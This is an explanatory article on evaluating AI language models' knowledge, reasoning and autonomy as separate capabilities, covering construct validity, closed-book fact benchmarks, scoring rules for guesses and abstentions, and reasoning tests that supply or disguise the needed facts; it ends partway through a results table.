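# Measuring Knowledge, Reasoning and Autonomy in AI Models as Separate Capabilities

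## What the three capabilities are and what it means to separate them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to a user. Researchers who evaluate these models commonly describe them by three capabilities: what a model knows, how well it reasons, and how much work it can finish without help. Separating the three helps identify how to fix a model's failures, because a model that lacks facts may need only reference material, which will do little for a model that draws the wrong conclusions from facts it already has. The three are hard to measure separately because most worthwhile test tasks require at least two of them.

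Knowledge here means the facts and concepts a model can produce from its parameters, the numbers set during training, without looking anything up. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading AI systems against a well-educated adult. One of its sample questions asks which molecule accepts electrons at the end of the electron transport chain in cellular respiration. Giving the answer, oxygen, takes recall and almost no reasoning.

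Reasoning means using available information to derive an answer that the model has neither been given nor memorised. Suppose a model is told that Ana finished a race ahead of Ben, Cho finished behind Ben, and Dev finished ahead of Ana, and is asked who came second. The answer, Ana, follows from these statements alone and requires no facts about racing.

Autonomy here means the ability to complete a long task without human help. For example, a model might have to move two years of a company's expense records to a new accounting program, check that the totals agree and track down any mismatches. This takes hundreds of small actions, few of them difficult. The hard part is keeping track of progress, catching its own mistakes and finishing the task. In ordinary speech, "autonomy" can also mean permission or initiative to act without being asked, but those are different properties.

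Fixing a hospital program that calculates paracetamol doses for children can require all three capabilities. Suppose a nurse reports that some doses look too high, and the program has prescribed 660 milligrams for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, or 44 pounds. A model needs the knowledge that a usual single dose is about 15 milligrams per kilogram, which makes 300 milligrams for this child. Without that fact, 660 could look normal, because an adult might well take that much. The model then has to reason that 660 is 2.2 times 300, that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, and that the program is probably treating a weight in pounds as a weight in kilograms. After that, it has to find the faulty line among thousands, correct it, confirm that no other calculation has changed, and search the records for other children who received the wrong dose. This requires autonomy, because the work may take hours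 with nobody there to answer questions. One model may miss that the dose is wrong, another may detect the error but blame the wrong cause, and a third may find the cause but break a different part of the program two hours in and stop. If the evaluator marks only whether the software works at the end, all three models get zero.

The distinction between knowledge and reasoning is a matter of degree. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by how much a model must transform information to reach an answer. It calls a set of tasks knowledge-centric when most of its questions need little beyond recall, and reasoning-centric when most need inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state, though it notes that most tasks need both knowledge and reasoning.

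### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Psychologists made a similar distinction long before language models existed. In a 1943 paper quoted at length in *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016), Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into two kinds. Fluid ability was a "purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material was new or old. Crystallised ability consisted of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which a person had first acquired by using fluid ability and could now exercise without it. Brown's archival work shows that Cattell took much of this from Donald Hebb and renamed what Hebb had called intelligence A and intelligence B. Cattell also saw that intelligence tests do not separate the two abilities. He wrote that the tests capture the combined results of both at every age, with fluid ability predominant in childhood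 and crystallised ability setting the peaks of adult performance.

John Horn, who developed the theory with Cattell, later expanded the pair into a longer list. John Carroll used a huge collection of earlier test results to arrange human abilities in three tiers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and one general ability at the top. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, Horn and Carroll arrived at essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities. Their work is now known jointly as Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. McGrew (2023), who worked with both men, describes the union in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* as an arranged marriage that a test author brokered in 1999 for practical reasons. Horn thought the general ability was a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might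 reflect something in the brain but conceded that it might also be a mathematical artifact.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten domains for grading AI from this theory. Two of them, general knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning, closely resemble crystallised and fluid ability. Autonomy has no direct counterpart in the tradition. The nearest item on the list is planning, which falls under reasoning and involves devising a sequence of actions but not carrying it out. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten human-like faculties and also has no entry for autonomy. It puts planning under "executive functions" and treats tests of complete real-world workflows as a separate exercise that complements the ten. Evaluators can therefore draw on a century of human testing to measure knowledge and reasoning, but mostly not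 to measure autonomy.

Developmental psychologists use "core knowledge" in another sense, to mean the concepts of objects, agents, number and space that emerge early in humans. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes these concepts.

### Capability and score

An evaluator observes a score and infers a capability. Scores usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks (its items) and a rule for marking them. If a model answers 80 of 100 items on a chemistry benchmark correctly, the score describes its performance on those items. An evaluator who concludes from this that the model is good at chemistry may be wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) treats capabilities as what social scientists call constructs, quantities that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers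 measure constructs indirectly through indicators, and every indicator carries error. For example, an item may be confusingly worded or have a wrong answer in the key, or it may have been in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination.

Even on a sound reasoning item, a correct answer may come from recall rather than reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 as an example of a reasoning item, with 21 as the correct continuation. A model gets the same mark whether it works out that each number is the sum of the two before it or recognises the Fibonacci numbers, which are common in textbooks, and recalls the next one.

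Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its internal components and because the model alone may perform very differently from the product people use. A model without tools cannot edit a file, so an autonomy score always measures the model and harness together.

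A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong when one score has to stand for two capabilities. Suppose that every item on a benchmark requires the model to recall a fact and then to draw an inference from it, and that an item counts as correct only if both steps succeed. Model A recalls the fact 90 per cent of the time and draws the inference 50 per cent of the time. Model B has the opposite profile. If success at one step is independent of success at the other, their expected scores are:

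- Model A: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- Model B: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

One of these models needs more facts and the other needs better reasoning, but both get the same score. A model that succeeds about 67 per cent of the time at each step would also score 0.45. More items of the same sort would make the 0.45 more precise but would not show which step needs work, because the evaluator has one equation and two unknowns. The tie does not depend on the two steps being independent. Model A's score would rise to 0.5 if its failures at the two steps coincided as often as possible and fall to 0.4 if they never coincided, and the same limits apply to model B.

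A second measurement can distinguish the two models. If the evaluator includes the needed fact in the question, and the model reads it correctly, the model no longer has to recall it, so model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 0.9. Autonomy adds another unknown. If the items were long jobs without the fact supplied, and each model had a 0.8 chance of finishing a job once it had the right answer, both would score 0.36, and there would be even more possible explanations for that score.

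### Two checks on a test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers say it measures. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954, and Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Campbell and Fiske set out two checks that researchers still use in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). The checks are convergent validity, which requires tests of the same capability to agree with each other, and discriminant validity, which requires tests of different capabilities to diverge. Bean, Kearns and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025).

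Kearns gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath. Both are mathematics benchmarks, so a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as closely with scores on history trivia, there is no evidence that MATH and FrontierMath measure a shared ability that is specifically mathematical. Both may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

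A test can thus fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of "mental alertness", meaning general intelligence. Campbell and Fiske compared three parts of the social test: memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. The correlations among these were 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two of the parts correlated more strongly with parts of the mental alertness test: sense of humour at 0.48 with comprehension, and recognition of mental states at 0.47 with vocabulary. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate dimension.

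They also warned that tests may agree because they share a method. For example, multiple-choice tests of knowledge and of reasoning both reward skill at answering multiple-choice questions. The warning holds for language models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied a group of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, and found that a shared answer and marking format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

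### Three kinds of separateness

"Separate" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Knowledge and reasoning are separate in concept because we can coherently describe a model that can recite the dose of every drug but cannot multiply, and establishing this requires no experiment. They are separate in a test if the score changes with one but not with the other. They are separate across models if a model's level of knowledge poorly predicts its level of reasoning.

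Two capabilities could be distinct and separately measurable but still correlate across models. Arm length and leg length have this relationship in humans. A tape measure can take either one without interference from the other, yet people with long arms generally have long legs. If four models had success rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 at pure recall, and each had the same success rate at pure inference as at recall, a flawless knowledge test and a flawless reasoning test would correlate perfectly across the four. The pair would then fail the discriminant check as badly as two copies of one test.

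The broadest application of the two checks to date has this ambiguity. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities and the rest on safety. Model rankings on a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely as rankings on two benchmarks of the same kind. Assuming one shared ability also predicted models' answers to individual items about as well as assuming two. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts. As they acknowledge, however, they did not first adjust for each model's general level, so the tests may mix knowledge with reasoning, or the models may be good at both or bad at both. The comparison did not include autonomy, because every task was a single exchange.

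Freiesleben sees no straightforward way to resolve such conflicts between theory and scores. The fault may lie in the tests, in the theory of how the capabilities relate, or in both. He advises suspecting the benchmarks first, since their designers have only begun to adopt the validation practices of psychology. That seems right as a working rule, but it does not explain the four imaginary models above. Factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables behind many scores, does not solve the problem either. A factor summarises how test-takers differ and, as *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* points out, need not correspond to any particular mental process.

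Hebb described this problem in people in a paper for a 1940 meeting. As children grow, he wrote, their abilities mature at about the same rate, so the abilities correlate and a single general level is a useful summary. Disease or injury could make them diverge. A patient might have the vocabulary of a superior adult and a seven-year-old's memory for designs. After surgeons removed his right temporal lobe to treat epilepsy, one man scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal tests. Healthy children's scores would not have predicted such a gap. Hebb considered a composite score useless in cases like these and wanted a separate test for each ability.

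## Testing what a model knows

The standard test of a model's knowledge is closed-book. The model answers factual questions without documents, search or other tools, so the facts can come only from its parameters. The questions are short and need as little inference as possible. A mistake at any step in building the test can make a model seem more or less knowledgeable than it is.

### Building a closed-book test

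The first step is to choose the facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions on subjects from politics to television. Human annotators wrote each question, looked at four answers to it from OpenAI models, and kept it only if at least one was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly, but its score can't be read as the share of all facts it knew, because the questions were ones that similar models had already tended to miss.

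The evaluator also needs some reason to think the facts were in the model's training data. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only facts that Wikipedia supports, because developers have very likely trained their models on Wikipedia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, aims to test facts that people need at work. Its 6,000 questions come from authoritative sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

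Each question needs one short answer that will not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so SimpleQA's annotators had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to name the season when asking about a character's partner in a television series, because the answer could change in later seasons.

Clues are harder to control. A question can give too much away. For example, "Which Norwegian explorer led the first party to the South Pole?" is easier than "Who led the first party to the South Pole?" because "Norwegian" rules out Scott. A question can also depend on a source that the model cannot see. Jackson and colleagues used a language model to write their questions, and an early version of one asked what error occurs "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone looking at the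 right page of documentation. The revised question asks which type of error the programming language JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete super.prop. They dropped a question about when the documentation for another language was last modified, because knowing a language doesn't require knowing that date.

Checking catches some of the remaining faults. For SimpleQA, a second annotator answered every question independently, and OpenAI discarded any question on which the two annotators disagreed. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the questions that were left. From the mismatches, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent of the items were still faulty. Some asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air, and others had answers on which reputable sources disagreed. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 cleaner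 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The redundant questions they identified included 119 on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

Another language model usually grades the answers by comparing each one with the key. AA-Omniscience uses four grades. If the key gives the energy content of a type of coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. When the key is too exact, a grader can reject numbers that are close enough. SimpleQA's original grader rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to such answers. They also tightened the rule for hedging, so that a model gets no credit for listing the right answer among several candidates without choosing one.

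### Scoring guesses and "I don't know"

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. On multiple-choice tests it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly among K options for the rest. Its expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/K, and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

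Correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 39 per cent to about 19 per cent on a test with four options per question, but only to about 32 per cent on a test with ten, which is why some newer tests offer ten. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. If a model could always rule out two of four options but never choose between the other two, it would score 50 per cent, and its corrected score would imply that it knew a third of the answers.

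Blind guesses rarely succeed on questions without options, but guessing can still raise a model's accuracy, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. Wei and colleagues discuss a rule that removes this incentive by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −w for a wrong answer. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)w, so it should answer only when q is above w/(1 + w). A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50 per cent, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90 per cent. On a multiple-choice test with K options, a penalty of 1/(K − 1) sets the threshold at chance and gives the same result as the correction for guessing if the model answers every question.

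SimpleQA's own headline measure, the F-score, is weaker. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions, which equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. An extra guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40 per cent therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 20 per cent chance of being right.

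AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. Its index is:

100 × (correct − incorrect) / (correct + partially correct + incorrect + abstained)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions neither add nor subtract points. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calls it the Net Score but keeps the scale and the treatment of abstentions. Most models score lower on this version than on the original because it dropped questions that had become too easy, not because the models got worse. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right.

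Three imaginary models taking a test of 100 questions show how these measures come apart:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 33% | 20 |
| C | 25 | 3 | 72 | 25% | 4% | 22 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but B abstains on 40 questions that it would probably have got wrong, and its index is 40 points higher. Unlike accuracy, the index therefore reflects whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer. B is much better for someone who cannot check the answers. But C scores slightly higher than B on the index while answering far fewer questions correctly, so the index is a poor measure of knowledge alone. When AA-Omniscience first appeared, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested.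 Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components in its broader ranking of models, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The two also diverge in real models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led AA-Omniscience v1.1 with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a Net Score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was close behind the leaders at 8 per cent, so a model does not need to know much to avoid making things up.

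To abstain, a model must be both aware of its ignorance and willing to admit it. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told that it is better to decline than to be wrong, but a model might register its uncertainty and answer anyway. Wei and colleagues tested awareness more directly by asking models for a percentage confidence with each answer. The models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but was consistently too high. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being right.

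A scoring rule can use such probabilities instead of abstentions. Artificial Analysis does this in its Decision Index, which is for models that choose among fixed options. Each question is worth 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²) points, where p is the model's probability for its chosen answer and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer gets 9.5 points at 90 per cent confidence and 45.5 at 30 per cent. The score averages over every possible threshold for answering, so the index doesn't need to set a single penalty for wrong answers.

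### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

SimpleQA tests recall almost exclusively. Haas and colleagues ran a classifier over the cleaned version, and it labelled 3.7 per cent of the questions as needing reasoning, such as working out the gap between two dates. The best-known tests of knowledge mix recall with reasoning much more.

MMLU, released in 2020, was the standard knowledge test for years. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and ranges from elementary to professional level. Many questions only require remembering a definition. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which is "appeal to ignorance". A college physics question, however, may require remembering a formula and then doing a calculation.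 *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which introduced Humanity's Last Exam, notes that leading models were already scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU by then. A successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question and puts more weight on reasoning.

GPQA moved further towards testing whether a model can derive an answer. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent right after spending an average of more than half an hour on each question with free use of the web, while experts in the field got 65 per cent. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. These figures show that the questions are hard to look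 up, but not that they need much reasoning, because a specialist, or a model that has read the specialist literature, might remember the answer. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) says the questions often combine specialist knowledge with logic, but that prompting models to write out their steps does not consistently raise GPQA scores.

GPQA no longer separates the best models. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on the Diamond subset when the benchmark came out. In the final results of Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, dated September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 95.45 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20 and Grok 4.6 with 94.70. The leader missed nine of the 198 questions, and the gap between first and third place was one and a half questions. The testing firm Vals AI has since archived the benchmark, and the research group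 Epoch AI calls it clearly saturated.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was meant to leave more room for scores to rise. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, who competed for a share of $500,000. Epoch AI describes the questions as requiring graduate-level expertise or highly specialised knowledge, and a quick web search will not answer them. In April 2025 the best model in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* scored 18.57 per cent.

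Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, describes HLE as a test of both depth of reasoning, through hard mathematical problems, and breadth of knowledge. A newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, so an evaluator can report the two scores separately. Artificial Analysis, however, counts all of HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions as a test of reasoning in its Decision Index. Of these benchmarks, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience offer the best evidence about recall. A higher score on GPQA or HLE could reflect more knowledge, better reasoning or both.

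### Knowledge that a model has but does not produce

A model may know a fact and still fail a recall question about it, either because the question is ambiguous, as some of SimpleQA's are, or because the model declines to answer. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5 per cent of the questions. It answered 19.2 per cent of all the questions correctly, compared with 55.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the questions each model attempted, their accuracy was almost equal, at 54.1 and 55.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4 may have known some of the answers it withheld, so its accuracy on all the questions gives only a lower limit on its knowledge.

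A model may also fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out how often this happens. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. They then asked four questions without the passage. Two ran in the same direction as the text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two ran in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it usually got all four right.

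Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without step-by-step thinking they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. The definitions explain only part of this gap. A model could show storage by passing either of two tasks but had to pass four to show knowledge. Even on questions that ran in the same direction as the text, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored, and on reverse questions it recalled 74 per cent. When the reverse questions were multiple choice, models did at least about as well on them as on the direct ones, which shows that they could recognise answers they could not produce.

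The same pattern held for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from the obscure pages and 84.6 per cent of those from the popular ones. Rephrasing a clear question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Poor wording can spoil a question, but the choice between two good wordings seems to matter little.

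### Does thinking improve recall?

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that this helps models recall facts such as someone's birthday, though it is less obvious why it would help with recall than with a mathematical problem. In models trained to think in this way, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of those it did not seem to have stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed on 11 to 12 per cent of all the facts with thinking turned on.

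Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the stored knowledge. With thinking on, the models were more accurate and found correct answers that 100 attempts without thinking had failed to produce. Thinking did not help more on questions that required reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, so the models were probably not breaking the questions into parts.

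Some of the gain came from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with this filler, which contained no information. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Past about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), more filler made the results worse.

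The content of the reasoning mattered too. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got it right when thinking let it list the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, deleted any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model then named the right king, and across the benchmark such lists of facts produced most of the improvement that thinking did. Recalling related facts can help a model retrieve an answer, much as it helps people.

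A model's reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when every factual claim in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both more false claims and more wrong answers, which would explain some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

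These findings make it harder to separate knowledge from reasoning. A benchmark may still be testing recall even if scores rise when thinking is turned on. Knowledge scores also depend on whether thinking was on, so evaluators need to report that setting.

### What search tools change

Letting a model search changes the test even more. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, while the best model without tools scored 55 per cent. The questions were the same, but the model now had to find a page and read it. A high score with search is good evidence that a product can answer factual questions, but very little evidence of what is in the model's parameters.

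Supplying text can also help models on tests that people regard as measuring reasoning. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) found that retrieved documents improved scores on a suite that included MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This suggests that missing facts cause some of the errors on those tests, although a retrieved document might also contain part of the reasoning.

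A model that can search still needs stored knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request before it can search efficiently. In a doctor's note, "MS" might mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a model that knows only the first will search for the wrong thing when the note means one of the others. The outsiders who tried GPQA's four-option questions scored only nine percentage points above chance, even with the whole web and plenty of time.

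## Testing reasoning while holding knowledge fixed

A closed-book knowledge test keeps inference to a minimum, so that a wrong answer points to a missing fact. A reasoning test must instead keep differences in knowledge from affecting the score. To do this, evaluators can supply the facts, replace real names with invented ones, generate new problems from a rule, or use puzzles that require very few facts. All of these designs control the question, unlike methods that analyze an answer the model has already given.

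### How recall can pass for reasoning

These designs guard mainly against contamination. If a word problem and its worked solution appear in the training data, the model may recall both the answer and the steps, and its response would look like flawless reasoning to a grader.

If a model has memorised a share m of the items and can reason its way to the answer on a share r of the others, its expected score S is:

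S = m + (1 − m)r

A model that has memorised 40 per cent of the items and can solve half of the rest scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A model that has memorised none of the items but can solve 70 per cent of them gets the same score, although it reasons better.

Old benchmarks are especially vulnerable. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark whose questions each require facts from several documents. Its designers wanted questions that models could not answer without the documents. Llama-3.3-70B, a much newer model, scores over 26 per cent without them. (The measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit when some of the words in an answer match the key.)

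Ordinary knowledge can have the same effect even if no test item has leaked. A model that has never seen the question "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" may still have learned that Reynolds was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver, so it can answer without reading any of the documents. The evaluator therefore has to control the facts the items rely on as well as keep the items secret.

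### Supplying the knowledge

The most direct way to hold knowledge fixed is to give every model the knowledge it needs. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions drawn from theoretical research papers published between 2023 and 2025. Doctoral students wrote the questions in their own fields, along with the answer to each, a step-by-step solution, and a list of the concepts the solution requires, such as theorems and formulas. They then collected a set of papers for each question, none of which gives the answer. Some of these papers explain the required concepts, and the rest are distractors, which cover the same topic but contain none of those concepts.

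Each model answers the same questions in four settings, and only the supplied information changes. The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

| What the model receives | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.2 | 65.8 | 55.9 |
| Question and concepts | 80.9 | 83.8 | 75.4 |
| Question and relevant papers | 68.3 | 71.4 | 62.9 |
| Question, relevant papers and distractors | 53.7 | 71.1 | 51.2 |

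Ying and colleagues define three losses as differences between these settings. For Gemini 3 Pro they are:

- Knowledge loss (concepts minus question only): 80.9 − 64.2 = 16.7 points
- Retrieval loss (concepts minus relevant papers): 80.9 − 68.3 = 12.6 points
- Noise loss (relevant papers minus papers with distractors): 68.3 − 53.7 = 14.6 points

Gemini 3 Pro lost 16.7 points when it had to come up with the concepts itself. It lost 12.6 points when it had to find them in relevant papers, and another 14.6 when it also had to ignore distractors. (The results table uses "retrieval loss" differently, for the sum of the last two losses, 27.2 points.) When given every concept, the model still got 19.1 per cent of the questions wrong, and those errors are the best evidence here of weak reasoning.

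GPT-5.2 scored within three points of Gemini 3 Pro both on the bare question and when given the concepts, but distractors lowered its score by only 0.3 points. An evaluator who tested the two models only with the full set of papers would have seen a 17-point gap. That gap came mainly from how well the models handled irrelevant papers, but the evaluator could easily have credited GPT-5.2 with much better reasoning.

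On average, the models did worse with the full set of papers than with none. Ying and colleagues suggest that documents can pull a model away from a line of reasoning that would have worked, without giving it a new one. They also cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters, because some models could not handle the full length, and this may have contributed by removing passages the models needed.

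The 14 models in the main experiment also answered more than half of the bare questions correctly. This is surprising because the students had screened the questions with an AI model before accepting them. The model tried each question three times without the concepts, and the students kept it only if all three answers were wrong. With the concepts, the model had to be right at least once and wrong at least once. A model may be able to answer questions that another model got wrong, so evaluators have to repeat this sort of screening for each new model.

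Subtracting the scores to measure missing knowledge also has a weakness, because the result depends on how well the model reasons. Suppose two models each know the concepts for half of the questions and fail whenever they lack them. If the first reasons correctly 80 per cent of the time when it has the concepts, supplying them raises its score from 40 to 80 per cent. If the second reasons correctly only 20 per cent of the time, its score rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Their knowledge losses are 40 and 10 points, although they know the same amount. Dividing the score without the concepts by the score with them gives one half for both models. In the real data, this ratio is 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 49.3 per cent without the concepts and 72.4 per cent with them.

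Giving a model a list of concepts may also remove part of the reasoning. The list contains exactly what the solution needs, so the model no longer has to work out which ideas are relevant. Without the list, a model might know a theorem but fail to identify it as relevant, much as the models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored facts that they could not recall. The knowledge loss counts this failure as missing knowledge, just as it does when the model never learned the theorem.

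Even with the concepts supplied, the questions still required plenty of reasoning. Accuracy still fell as the number of concepts in a question rose. According to a language model's check of the written reasoning of five of the models, they applied, on average, only 69 per cent of the concepts on the list.

### Making the knowledge useless

Gu and colleagues took the opposite approach in SynthWorlds, where stored facts do not help. The benchmark has two collections of more than 6,000 documents each. Both describe the same network of people, places and organisations, but one uses real names and the other invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

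To build the two worlds, the researchers took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model rename everything that had a proper name. They also shifted all the dates by the same number of years. The language model wrote the fictional documents first, so that it could not add facts about the real people. The researchers then put the real names back to make the second collection. Finally, they told a model that each fictional page was a real page in disguise, asked it to guess the subject, and deleted every page it guessed correctly.

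The sentences, the links between pages and the steps needed to reach an answer are the same in both worlds. So are general ideas, such as what a university is or that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The only thing that changes is whether a model's memory of particular people and places is any use. If P_R is a model's score in the real world and P_S is its score in the fictional one, the knowledge advantage gap is:

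KA = P_R − P_S

One of the two tasks is to answer questions that combine facts from two or more pages, such as the one about Ryan Reynolds, who becomes Derek Veylan in the fictional version. The other is to get from one page to another by clicking links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, in at most 30 steps. The first task uses the F1 score and the second uses the share of targets reached. The table gives the gap in points for two of the six models, followed by how much it changed when the models had more information:

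| Task and setting | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | About 20 | About 20 |
| Questions, one search for documents | 4.0 wider | 1.3 wider |
| Questions, searching and reasoning in turns | 5.2 narrower | 10.3 narrower |
| Navigation, links only | About 30 | About 20 |
| Navigation, links and page text | 9.3 narrower | 7.0 narrower |

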